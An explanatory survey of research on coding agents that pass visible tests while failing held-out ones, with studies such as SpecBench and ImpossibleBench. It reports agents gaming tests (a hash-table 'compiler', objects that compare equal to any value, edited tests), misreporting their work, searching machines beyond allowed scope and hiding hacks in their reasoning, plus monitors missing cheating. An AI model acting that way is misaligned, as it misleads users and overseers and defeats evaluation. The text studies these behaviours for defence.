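*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses held-out tests to measure how much a visible test suite overstates the quality of an agent's program. Each of its 30 tasks has a written specification and, on average, 59 visible and 93 held-out tests. The reference programs, which pass every test, range from about 1,500 lines for a JSON parser to about 110,000 for an operating-system kernel.

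Each visible test exercises a single feature, while the held-out tests combine features. For a database, the visible tests check separately that it can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A held-out test might do all three in one query. The measure is the gap

Δ = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

A program that passes 98% of the visible tests and 60% of the held-out ones has a gap of 38 percentage points.

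Zhao and colleagues ran three agents about 2,000 times in all: Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source OpenCode with several other models. Nearly all runs scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but held-out scores varied widely. The gap between the two scores tended to be larger on larger tasks. The 90th percentile of the gap, which one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

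Size is only a rough predictor, since the fitted trend accounts for about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Some tasks also have few held-out tests. The SQL database has only 11, so each one is worth about 9 points.

Models that scored higher on MMLU, an exam of general knowledge, had smaller gaps, but even the strongest models had some gap. Strong and weak models had nearly the same visible scores.

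More searching did not remove the gap either. Each agent worked inside an outer loop that repeatedly prompted it to improve its program. One loop, AIDE, kept a tree of programs and expanded the one with the best visible score. The others, Linear and Autoresearch, followed a single line of revisions, and Autoresearch also kept the best version so far. Claude Code's average gap was between 43 and 48 points with all three loops. In several settings the largest gaps grew as the search went on.

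An earlier study by the same group, included with *SpecBench*, found a similar pattern when agents tried to speed up kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips. In 73.8% of cases, the kernel ran faster by itself but did not speed up the training of a full model. The gap between the success rates for kernels alone and for full training widened from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. Some of these speedups may be legitimate, since a faster kernel does not always make training noticeably faster.

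The most extreme program in *SpecBench* came from Codex, which was asked to write a C compiler. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a hash table. The resulting 2,900-line "compiler" looked up each test program in the table and produced the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. AIDE ranked programs by their visible score, so it discarded this much better program and kept the lookup table.

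Showing the agents tests that combine features helped on only some tasks. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database, grew by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these tests help when an agent could build the right program but lacks the information to do so, and can widen the gap when the combinations are too hard for it.

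### What the gap measures

Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking. They argue that the held-out tests add no requirements to the specification, so a program that satisfies the specification would pass both suites. This shows that a program with a gap is incomplete or wrong, but an agent can write such a program without exploiting anything.

A test that combines features is harder to pass, even for an honest programmer. Suppose each feature works 97% of the time and failures are independent. A test of one feature then passes 97% of the time, and a test that needs five passes 0.97⁵ = 86% of the time, a gap of 11 points. This effect would not produce the lookup table's 97-point gap, but many of the gaps fall between 11 and 97 points.

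The researchers read a selection of the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. A more common failure was "feature isolation", in which features work separately but not together. One SQL database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out tests, because its code for grouping rows could not use columns from a join. Zhao and colleagues say that this was not deliberate. Their finding about stronger models also fits a failure of integration better than a motive to cheat, since stronger models are better at making parts work together.

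*SpecBench* also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, according to the paper, under continuous human supervision. The compiler's development had relied on the GCC torture suite, a collection of more than 900 test programs, and had not involved *SpecBench*. It still had a gap of 14.5 points, almost entirely because it failed to reject invalid programs, such as one that calls a function with too many arguments. The torture suite checks only valid programs, so it could not reveal this problem.

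The 14.5 points probably understate the problem. Of the 299 held-out tests, 150 came from the torture suite, which this compiler passes in full. If it passed all 150, it passed only about two-thirds of the other 149.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and compares the gap between visible and held-out scores with a language-model judge's assessment of what the agent did. Runs that the judge labelled as reward hacking had significantly larger gaps, but most runs did at least slightly worse on held-out data. The judge had access to the held-out scores, so its labels are weak evidence that a larger gap indicates reward hacking.

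The gap measures overfitting, which is how much worse a program does on tests that its author could not see, whatever the reason. A small gap does not prove that the program is good or that the agent was honest. A compiler that fails every test has a gap of zero, and an agent that copies somebody else's correct solution would also pass the held-out tests.

### Tests that contradict the request

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, looked for cheating more directly by changing the tests in programming tasks to contradict the written description. An agent that follows the description must fail these tests, so an agent's pass rate on these tasks is its "cheating rate".

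In a "one-off" task, the researchers changed a single expected value. For example, one function should count certain whole numbers between 10 and 20, and the altered test requires 3 instead of the correct answer, 2. In a "conflicting" task, they kept the original test and added another that requires a different result for the same input. They made both kinds from 103 difficult LiveCodeBench problems and 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues. The agents could read and edit the tests, but the researchers told them not to make edits, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description.

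GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, each of which involves a single function. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, pass rates depended on the instructions and on whether the agent had a convenient way to give up.

| Conflicting SWE-bench tasks | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser instructions | 66% | – | 55% |
| Strict instructions | 54% | 49% | 50% |
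| Strict instructions, with an option to flag the task for a person | 9% | 12% | Much smaller reduction |

The wording of the instructions mattered even more on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. When told only to implement the specification and leave the tests alone, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time. The strict instructions lowered the rate to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3.

Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but the agents then solved fewer of the original tasks, which were possible to solve. Making the tests read-only restored performance on those tasks and prevented the agents from editing the tests. This helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. It did not prevent subtler methods, which GPT-5 and o3 used more often. Some programs detected a particular test, some counted how many times they had been called and changed their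 output accordingly, and others returned an object written to compare as equal to any expected value.

Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average success rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised the cheating rate on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%.

Zhong and colleagues say that any pass on an impossible task must involve a shortcut that violates the specification. That is a little too strong as a claim about motive. In a one-off task, an agent might reasonably suppose that the test is right and the description is out of date. A conflict can also have an innocent solution, as in one of their examples, where an error message has to match two different names and a message that mentions both would satisfy both requirements. It is much harder to excuse an agent that passes by creating an object that compares equal to everything.

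Zhong and colleagues also found that more capable models generally cheated more, the opposite of the trend in *SpecBench*. The two results are compatible because it takes skill both to build a working database and to find a way past an impossible test.

Language-model monitors that read the agents' records detected 86–89% of the cheating on the LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. In one case that a monitor missed, the agent had justified wrong behaviour as "backward compatibility". The researchers could not tell whether the agent had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

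### Newer models

Later models do better on tests of this kind, though not consistently. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, that model hacked 37.5% of a set of impossible coding problems, and 20.0% when its prompt discouraged hacking. The older Claude Opus 4.6 hacked 45.0% and 37.5%, respectively.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a larger improvement. In coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty, GPT-5.6 Sol gave misleading final reports, such as claiming checks it had not made, four times as often as its successor Astra. OpenAI also gave both models extremely difficult hacking exercises with an easier, off-limits target planted in the surrounding system. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. Astra solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs, so it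 nearly always failed without taking the shortcut.

OpenAI cautions that the exercise had only two planted targets, and that a zero rate does not show that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere. OpenAI also simulated Astra's work on more than 54,000 of its own employees' coding tasks. Astra still sometimes exceeded its authority, though it received about half as many serious flags as Sol.

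How often a model reward hacks can depend as much on the task as on the model. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) gave 17 models 38 tasks each, without suggesting that they cheat. Every model hacked at least three of the tasks. The hacking rate was 30.5% on tasks that resembled a research pipeline and 2.9% on more specialised ones.

*Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) also found that agents differed in how often they hacked and in the methods they used. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 averaged 1.6 and 0.8 hacks per run, and nearly all of these involved writing training data from the test questions they had failed. Two GPT models averaged 0.3 and 0.1, and their usual hack was to repeat the same experiment with different random seeds and keep the best score. No agent hacked the task based on a mathematics competition.

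These rates depend partly on who judges the runs. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) avoids the need for a judge by planting a known shortcut in each of 89 coding environments, so software can detect when an agent uses it.

Copying an existing solution is another way to pass tests without doing the work. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 and several recent Chinese models 20 difficult tasks from large open-source projects. The projects' developers had already fixed these problems, but Gui had removed the fixes from the test machines and blocked internet access. Nearly every model looked for the fixes anyway, usually after an honest attempt stalled. Some searched the project's stored history and then the rest of the machine.

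Gui found more of these attempts on harder tasks, whereas in *ImpossibleBench* agents cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easier. This may be because every task in *ImpossibleBench* was impossible, so an agent that understood the code quickly had more time to find a way to cheat.

Whether copying is cheating depends on what the user wants. Gui counts ordinary reading of a project's history and recalling a fix from training as honest. Someone who wants her software repaired might be happy with the official fix, but an evaluator who wants to know whether the model can solve new problems would learn nothing from it. Searching the whole machine is a worry in either case, because on a developer's own computer the search could reach passwords and unrelated projects.

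### Patches that pass and are still wrong

In SWE-bench, the agent does not see the tests that determine its score, so a wrong patch that passes them is more likely to be incomplete than fitted to the tests, unless the model remembers them from training. Several audits have checked how often wrong patches pass.

*What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two earlier studies. One was a manual review of 251 patches from an agent based on GPT-4, in which 12.75% were wrong but passed the tests. In the other, which covered three later systems, 7.8% of passing patches were wrong.

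Later audits searched harder for mistakes and found more. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests in two steps. It first wrote tests for code that affected the patch but that no existing test exercised. It then generated plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and wrote further tests to reject them. This resembles searching for distinguishing inputs, with the developers' own patch as the oracle. The new tests rejected about 20% of the previously passing patches (2,184 of 11,041) from the 30 highest-ranked submissions to SWE-bench Verified. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) notes that all 30 submissions changed rank.

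*SWE-Proof* (2026) used an AI auditor to check whether each passing patch would fail some test that the developers' patch would pass. The auditor found such a test for 26.8% of the passing patches. *RoboBugBench* (2026) cites another comparison in which 29.6% of passing patches behaved differently from the developers' version. It also cites a finding that at least one wrong patch can pass the tests for 77% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, though this doesn't measure how often agents write such patches.

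A patch that differs from the developers' version can still be correct, since the issue may not specify the behavior on which they differ. Wu, Feng and colleagues point out that *SWE-ABS* had to revise or remove tests for 53 of the 500 tasks before its main evaluation, because the tests required details specific to the developers' patch. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* describes the same fault in another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where a correction effort revised 102 tasks, 75 of them because the tests enforced details that the task did not specify. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers write such tests to check one particular change, not to accept every valid solution. Strengthening tests to catch more wrong patches can therefore also make them reject more correct ones.

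People who maintain the software apply a broader standard. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three Python projects to review 296 AI-written patches as if deciding whether to accept them. (PRs, or pull requests, are proposed changes to a project.) The maintainers did not know who had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of those.

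METR adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency by dividing each model's acceptance rate by that 68%, so a model whose patches they accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches did not fix the problem or broke other code, and others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions.

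The agents had one attempt each, while a human contributor can usually respond to comments and try again. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better. Nobody had told the agents what the maintainers' standards were, and the tests did not check for them. METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of meeting those standards.

Security is another requirement that ordinary tests often omit. Compagna (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 produced working code for 59.8% of 200 tasks based on real vulnerabilities, but secure code for only 19.0%. Compagna's employer sells security software, so it has an interest in such results, though the difference is large.

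### Training on tests that reward cheating

Some of these habits probably come from training. Reinforcement learning on code strengthens whatever behaviour passes the tests, including shortcuts.

Several experiments support this. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increased the rate at which models exploited flawed specifications. Zhao and colleagues cite two studies. In one, further reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. In the other, cheating in 1% of the examples a model first imitated led to widespread hacking in later training. Gui believes that models search for existing fixes because their training environments contained such fixes. This is plausible, since the models searched even when there were no fixes to find, but Gui did not train any models to test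 it.

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, rewarding them for passing tests on difficult competition problems. The testing software had three known weaknesses that let a program pass without solving the problem. The researchers counted a program as a hack only if it contained code that exploited one of these weaknesses, passed the weak tests, and failed when a stricter program checked its answers.

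In one version of the experiment, five prompts described the tricks. One then asked for hacking, one permitted it, one said nothing more, one prohibited it, and one added that only "dangerously misaligned AIs" would do it. With all five, the models learned to pass by hacking and solved almost nothing honestly. The prohibitions delayed the hacking and modestly reduced it, but they had a much larger effect on what some of the models wrote in their reasoning. The table shows how often the models openly acknowledged in their reasoning a hack that they went on to submit.

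| Prompt during training | Qwen (14 billion) | Qwen (7 billion) | Llama (8 billion) | Gemma (12 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Please hack | 98.0% | 98.7% | 91.0% | 99.3% |
| Hacking is okay | 99.0% | 98.6% | 97.7% | 99.9% |
| No further comment | 2.0% | 97.7% | 20.3% | 100.0% |
| Don't hack | 0.7% | 0.0% | 4.3% | 88.6% |
| Hacking is misaligned | 1.0% | 1.7% | 59.3% | 89.9% |

In the remaining cases, the reasoning omitted the trick or presented it as legitimate. The smaller Qwen model sometimes described its hack as a way to prevent hacking. When the researchers asked about the same trick in general terms, the model correctly identified it as a hack.

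This seems to conflict with *ImpossibleBench*, where strict instructions nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on short problems. But GPT-5 was given those instructions after its training had finished, whereas Hu and colleagues' models continued training under their instructions, with a reward for breaking them.

In a second version, the models learned about the testing software from synthetic documents before reinforcement learning began, and the prompt did not mention hacking. All four models still learned to hack. The Qwen models also wrote programs that hard-coded the expected answers. The stricter checker could not catch these programs because it used the same test inputs, and only held-out tests would have exposed them.

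Such training can also affect behaviour outside coding. In the earlier experiment on which Hu and colleagues based theirs, models that learned to hack their coding tests also did worse on separate alignment tests. Alignment scores did not worsen in a comparison run that penalised hacking. OpenAI says that it penalises cheating during Astra's training, and cites the planted-target exercise as evidence that the effect of this training carried over to a new situation.

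### How hacking spreads between agents

Hu and colleagues then let two of their trained models work alongside new agents that had not received this training. Before attempting a problem, each new agent saw several passing programs that a trained model had written for other problems. The table shows how often a new agent wrote a hack, without being told to cheat, after seeing ten of these programs.

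| New agent | Examples that changed how the tests reported results | Examples that ended the tests early |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |

A file that changes how tests report their results looks like an ordinary part of a test setup, which may be why agents copied it more readily than the other trick. Most of the smaller open models hardly copied either trick, perhaps because they did not understand them. GPT-5.5 can certainly understand them, so its low rate suggests reluctance. But when its first program failed and it saw the error messages, it turned to hacking in up to about a quarter of cases.

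Hacking also spread through shared notes and through plans written in ordinary language. It could continue after the original model had left, as each agent learned from the programs of the one before. Suppose each agent sees k earlier programs, and a small fraction x of passing programs are hacks. The chance that an agent sees exactly one hack is then about kx. If θ is the probability that it responds with a hack of its own, and u the probability that it passes honestly when it has seen none, the fraction of hacks among the next agent's passing programs is roughly

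(kθ / u) × x

Hacking spreads if kθ/u is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. With k = 5 and θ = 0.1, the ratio is 0.63 for an agent that solves 80% of problems honestly and 2 for one that solves 25%. Hacking therefore spreads more easily on hard problems, where there are fewer honest solutions to dilute it. On such problems, hacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro became more common along the chain, and the comments justifying them became more persuasive.

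The trained models in this experiment were deliberately trained to set a bad example. Models that had only read the synthetic documents, or had only received the reinforcement learning, spread almost no hacking. The experiment covers only three tricks in one testing system. It shows that capable agents can pick up hacking from other agents' code, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

When Hu and colleagues asked each agent whether its program genuinely solved the problem and let it revise its answer, every agent submitted fewer hacks, though most still submitted some. Separate reviewing agents blocked most hacks, but even the strictest reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers accepted more hacks when they could see that the program had passed its tests.

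## Which assumptions of program synthesis hold for coding agents

The argument for applying program synthesis methods to coding agents is that a synthesizer and an agent both return one of the many programs that satisfy an incomplete specification. Ranking candidate programs, asking well-chosen questions, running held-out tests and tightening the specification help a synthesizer's user get the program she wants, so they should also help an agent's supervisor. Lahiri makes a similar argument when he recommends distinguishing tests, as in TiCoder, to people who no longer read their agents' code.

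The conclusion follows only if the remedies depend on nothing except the incomplete specification. In the systems that researchers built, they usually depended on some of these conditions as well:

- The synthesizer treats the specification as evidence of what the user wants.
- It can represent every candidate program.
- It cannot alter its tests or reason about who will judge the result.
- The user can tell whether an output is right on a small input.
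- The programming language excludes most bad programs.

### Evidence of intent, or the goal itself

Reinforcement learning on test results gives the same reward to any two programs that pass, even if only one does what the user had in mind. FlashFill also treats all programs that fit the examples as equal at first, but it then chooses among them using a prior about what users want.

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) formalize the view that a specification is evidence. They consider a robot that encounters environments its designer did not have in mind when she wrote its reward function. They propose that the robot should treat the written reward as an observation about the true one, and interpret it in light of the environments she did have in mind.

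Suppose a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps the robot takes and the number of grass squares it crosses. Let w* be the weights the designer truly wants and w̃ the weights she writes down. Let f be the average feature counts of the robot's routes when it follows w̃ in the environment she had in mind. The model assumes that she tends to write rewards that lead to good behaviour there:

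P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β × w*·f)

Here w*·f is the true value of the robot's behaviour, and β measures how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives

P(w* | w̃) ∝ P(w*) × exp(β × w*·f) / Z(w*)

where Z(w*) adds up the same exponential over all the rewards she could have written instead. Now suppose her environment contained no lava. The lava count in f is then zero whatever she writes, so the lava weight has no effect on the exponential or on Z(w*). The robot should be exactly as uncertain about lava as it was before it read the reward, even if w̃ gives lava a weight of 0.

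The robot also has to act on its uncertainty. Suppose it earns 10 for reaching a target and loses 1 per step. A five-step route crosses one square of unfamiliar red terrain, and a nine-step route avoids it. The designer's reward gives red a weight of 0, but −10 and +10 are equally plausible.

| True weight of red | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −5 | 1 |
| 0 | 5 | 1 |
| +10 | 15 | 1 |

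A robot that takes the written reward literally chooses the short route, and so does one that averages over the three possibilities (5 against 1). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which is the long one. In their simulations, this let the robot avoid lava the designer had never thought about. The same caution would also make it avoid a pot of gold, and they expect it would be better to use the uncertainty to ask the designer follow-up questions.

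An input that no test covers is like the red square. If the tests don't determine what should happen on an empty list, for example, an agent that treated them as evidence would notice this and either ask or choose something safe. As usual, the approach requires a prior that gives some weight to the true intention or something close to it. The follow-up *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) relaxes this requirement slightly by letting the true reward take any form for which Bayesian inference is feasible.

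The difference between synthesizers and coding agents is less clear than it looks. Good synthesizers treat tests as evidence of the intended program, but not all synthesizers do. GenProg treated its tests purely as a goal. Training a model on test results also does not determine how it will interpret a test later. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) gave agents 20 small Python tasks, each with four tests that agreed with the written description and one that contradicted it. In one task, a palindrome checker had to ignore case and punctuation, but a test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The researchers told the agents to follow the description and not to change the test file, and said that the task would be accepted when every test passed.

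Two Claude models never cheated, but GPT-5.6, Qwen and DeepSeek models cheated in 86%, 69% and 65% of attempts, by editing the tests or by writing a special case for the test that contradicted the description. These three recognised the conflict in their reasoning 95% of the time but clearly disclosed it only 27% of the time. When Ozer and Nti added one sentence giving the description priority over any test that contradicted it, there was no cheating in any of 280 attempts. This included attempts by two further models that had cheated 69% and 100% of the time without the sentence.

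One could read the original prompt as saying that the tests decide what the user will accept. On that reading, an agent that satisfied the tests was acting on evidence of her wishes, though poor evidence. This does not excuse failing to mention the conflict, but it suggests that at least some of these models could understand the description and had not been told clearly which instruction took priority.

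Capable models are much better at working out intent than any earlier ranker. FlashFill's ranker used numerical features of programs and strings, whereas a language model can use the wording of the request, the names in the code and its knowledge of what people usually want. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested this on problems whose descriptions other researchers had deliberately made vague. On HumanEval, where the descriptions still included examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 87.9% of the problems in one attempt, only five percentage points fewer than with the original descriptions. Zhao and colleagues also think that stronger models do better on *SpecBench*'s held-out tests partly because they infer the abstractions behind the visible tests.

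Even an agent that infers intent well needs enough information to infer it from. On MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, ambiguous descriptions reduced Claude's success rate from 79.7% to 44.0%. For some of the problems it lost, the right answer could not be inferred from the description, so it should have asked for clarification. Models are poor at recognizing when they need to ask. In *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026), about half of the requirements that models flagged as ambiguous were clear. A supervisor can therefore expect an agent to guess well more often than FlashFill would, but can't rely on it to recognize when it is guessing.

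### A full candidate set, or a few samples

A synthesizer that keeps a version space can search the whole set of candidate programs for inputs on which their outputs differ. An agent normally delivers one program. A supervisor can ask for several, from one model or from many, but how much she learns from comparing them depends on whether their mistakes differ.

Engineers faced this question long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and the system runs every version and takes a majority vote. If failures are independent and each version fails on one input in a thousand, two given versions fail together on one input in a million. Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities, who were not to discuss the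 work with each other, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, roughly ten times as many as expected if they failed independently, and on two of those tests eight programs failed. Four programmers had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases at limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different ways, depending on which point is in the middle. Knight and Leveson suggest that different people make mistakes in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder than others.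 They do not blame the specification, which had already been debugged in an earlier experiment.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with agents. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200-test screen. On a million tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against 115 expected. The most common fault was in computing the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Ron and colleagues attribute many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, but this one looks like a geometry error, much like the students' mistakes.

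Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a vote among three. This comparison overstates the benefit, because one bad program produced more than half of all the individual failures. Without it, the single-program average would have been about 173. A better indication is that 68% of the trios never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs.

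*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured how independently programs fail, using 224 contest problems and 12 models. A vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. A vote among five programs from the same model achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Prompts that asked for unconventional solutions made almost no difference.

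The pattern also appears outside code. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. More accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even when different companies had built them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Shared errors also affect AI reviewers. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one.

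Samples from a single model can be even worse at revealing ambiguity. Richter and Papadakis drew ten programs for each of the blurred MBPP descriptions and compared their behaviour. All ten behaved identically on 50% to 73% of the problems, depending on the model and the kind of blurring. In one problem, the task was to find the maximum of a list that mixes numbers and text. All ten of Claude's programs returned the largest number, but the hidden tests required the largest whole number, so comparing the programs would not have revealed the other reading.

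They then simulated a system that asks the user a question whenever the samples disagree. On the five blurred benchmarks, the system returned a wrong program without asking a question for between 11% and 50% of the problems. More sampling can help, but it takes a lot of computation. If a model gives a different reading with probability 1%, the chance that k samples all miss it is 0.99ᵏ, and getting this below 5% takes about 300 samples.

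The best defence of sampling is that it can expose a mistake even when most of the programs share it. A majority vote fails in that case, but a distinguishing input needs only one program without the mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model (90.5%), but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Some models would have been right by luck because the questions were multiple-choice, whereas programs aren't chosen from a short list of options. Still, a supervisor with access to several companies' models would do better to look for inputs on which their programs disagree, and settle those cases herself, than to accept the majority's answer.

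She would also have to find the right inputs, and random ones may not be enough. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million, as the worst of the voting trios did, has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests.

### Tampering with the tests and reasoning about the judge

FlashFill cannot edit the user's examples, and it does not model whether anyone will check the column it fills. Coding agents can often edit test files, and they can reason about what a reviewer will check. These differences do not show that reward hacking is a new problem or that methods from program synthesis will not help with it.

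Program repair shows that a system can exploit weak tests without understanding them. GenProg made random edits, and the only information it got from its tests was a score, yet it routinely passed weak tests with bad programs. It also accidentally crashed its own test script and counted the crash as a pass. Exploiting a test requires only that the test is weak, that the search happens to reach a bad program that passes, and that the system keeps whatever passes. Fixes to the tests, such as checking outputs instead of exit codes, therefore work against both random search and coding agents.

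Reasoning lets an agent find shortcuts that random recombination of a program's existing lines would hardly ever produce, such as an object that compares equal to every expected value, or a compiler that looks up its answers in a table. An agent can also write comments that make a shortcut look sensible. GenProg left no explanation, so a developer who reads one of its patches and finds a feature deleted knows what has happened. Reading the code is thus a weaker safeguard against an agent than it was against earlier tools, even for people who have the time.

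There is fair evidence that agents often know they are breaking the rules. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes models that, in their reasoning, acknowledge a game's rules before breaking them and explicitly dismiss legitimate moves. A model that hacked once almost always did so again in the same run, but a model that consistently misunderstood the rules could do the same. The recorded reasoning is therefore the better evidence, as it is in Ozer and Nti's experiment.

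It is less clear that agents adjust their behaviour to the likelihood of being caught. In half of Ozer and Nti's main experiment, the prompt said that a human auditor would review every file change. This appeared to affect cheating, but the effect was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple hypothesis tests. Asking models what they would do was no better as a safeguard. When answering as themselves, the seven models in the study chose a shortcut in only one of 700 written dilemmas. GPT-5.6 never chose one, but it cheated in 86% of its coding attempts.

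Agents' ability to reason about a judge also brings an advantage that synthesis never had. Unlike GenProg, an agent can report that a test is wrong, though not reliably, and can respond to an explanation of what the tests are for, as the single added sentence showed. A supervisor can deal with much of the tampering by keeping the tests where the agent cannot change them. If the agent understands her tests well enough to pass them without doing what they were meant to check, she also needs tests it has not seen, chosen less predictably than she would choose them for GenProg.

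### Small inputs for large systems

A FlashFill user can see at once that "Los" is not a city. The result of a query on a small part of a database is nearly as easy to check. Given a table of five sales, she can add up the sales by region herself and compare her totals with the query's result.

Other behaviour has no single output to inspect. Suppose an account holds $100 and two withdrawals of $80 arrive together. For each one, the database reads the balance, checks that it is large enough, and writes the new balance. The user can say that one withdrawal should succeed and the other should fail. The two sets of three steps can interleave in 20 different orders. Without locking, both withdrawals succeed in 18 of them, because both read the balance before either has changed it. A test that runs one withdrawal after the other will pass every time. So even with a small input and a user who can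 serve as its oracle, one test run gives little evidence that the program is correct. For an operating system, an input is a history of requests, interrupts and hardware faults, and some failures, such as a slow memory leak, appear only after weeks.

The other difficulty is the number of histories. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the gap on *SpecBench* grows with the size of the task because connections between features multiply faster than tests of single features. Fifty features need 50 such tests, but they form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Even a user who could judge any one of these cases could not get through them all.

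Splitting the task into parts seems to make the inputs small again. If each component has a short specification, someone can test or verify it separately. This works only as well as the interfaces are specified. Knight and Leveson caution that their result concerns small pieces of software, and that many faults in large systems occur in the connections between components. Many of the faults in *SpecBench* occurred there too. Splitting also changes who can serve as the oracle. A shop owner knows what a refund should do to her accounts, but not what the storage layer should return when a page is missing from memory, so an engineer or an AI model has to decide what each component should do, and may get it wrong.

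Another way is to split the task by situation instead of by component. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) does this for robots. The designer writes a separate reward for each environment, which need not suit the others, and an algorithm treats all of them as observations of one true reward, as in inverse reward design. For a database, the user might decide how the program should handle refunds, then simultaneous withdrawals, then a power failure halfway through a payment. She can judge the behaviour in each case, but something still has to combine her answers into a single consistent program, and the cases she never considers remain unspecified.

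Short statements about the whole system can cover some of those cases. For example, money paid out plus money left in the account must equal money put in. The faulty withdrawals violate this because they pay out $160 and leave $20. Lahiri reports that one well-chosen invariant for a module can replace hundreds of specifications for individual functions, and that a system called VeriStruct verified nearly all the functions in 11 data-structure modules. He lists scaling beyond benchmark problems as an open challenge.

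Where a second implementation exists, a supervisor can also search for distinguishing inputs at full scale. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) applied this to mobile networks. Language models looked for points that the official specifications leave open and designed tests for them. The researchers ran the tests on two independently built systems, OAI and srsRAN, and found 60 cases in which the systems behaved differently. In one case, the specification has no rule for a message that names an inactive session. One system frees a session, while the other disconnects the device.

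For large software, this is probably the closest equivalent to the synthesizer's question. The search does not require a small program, and it replaces a vague worry about an enormous specification with 60 concrete cases. But someone who understands mobile networks has to decide what should happen in each case, and most new software has no second implementation. An agent could write one, but the two implementations could then share the same mistakes.

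### Restricting what an agent may write

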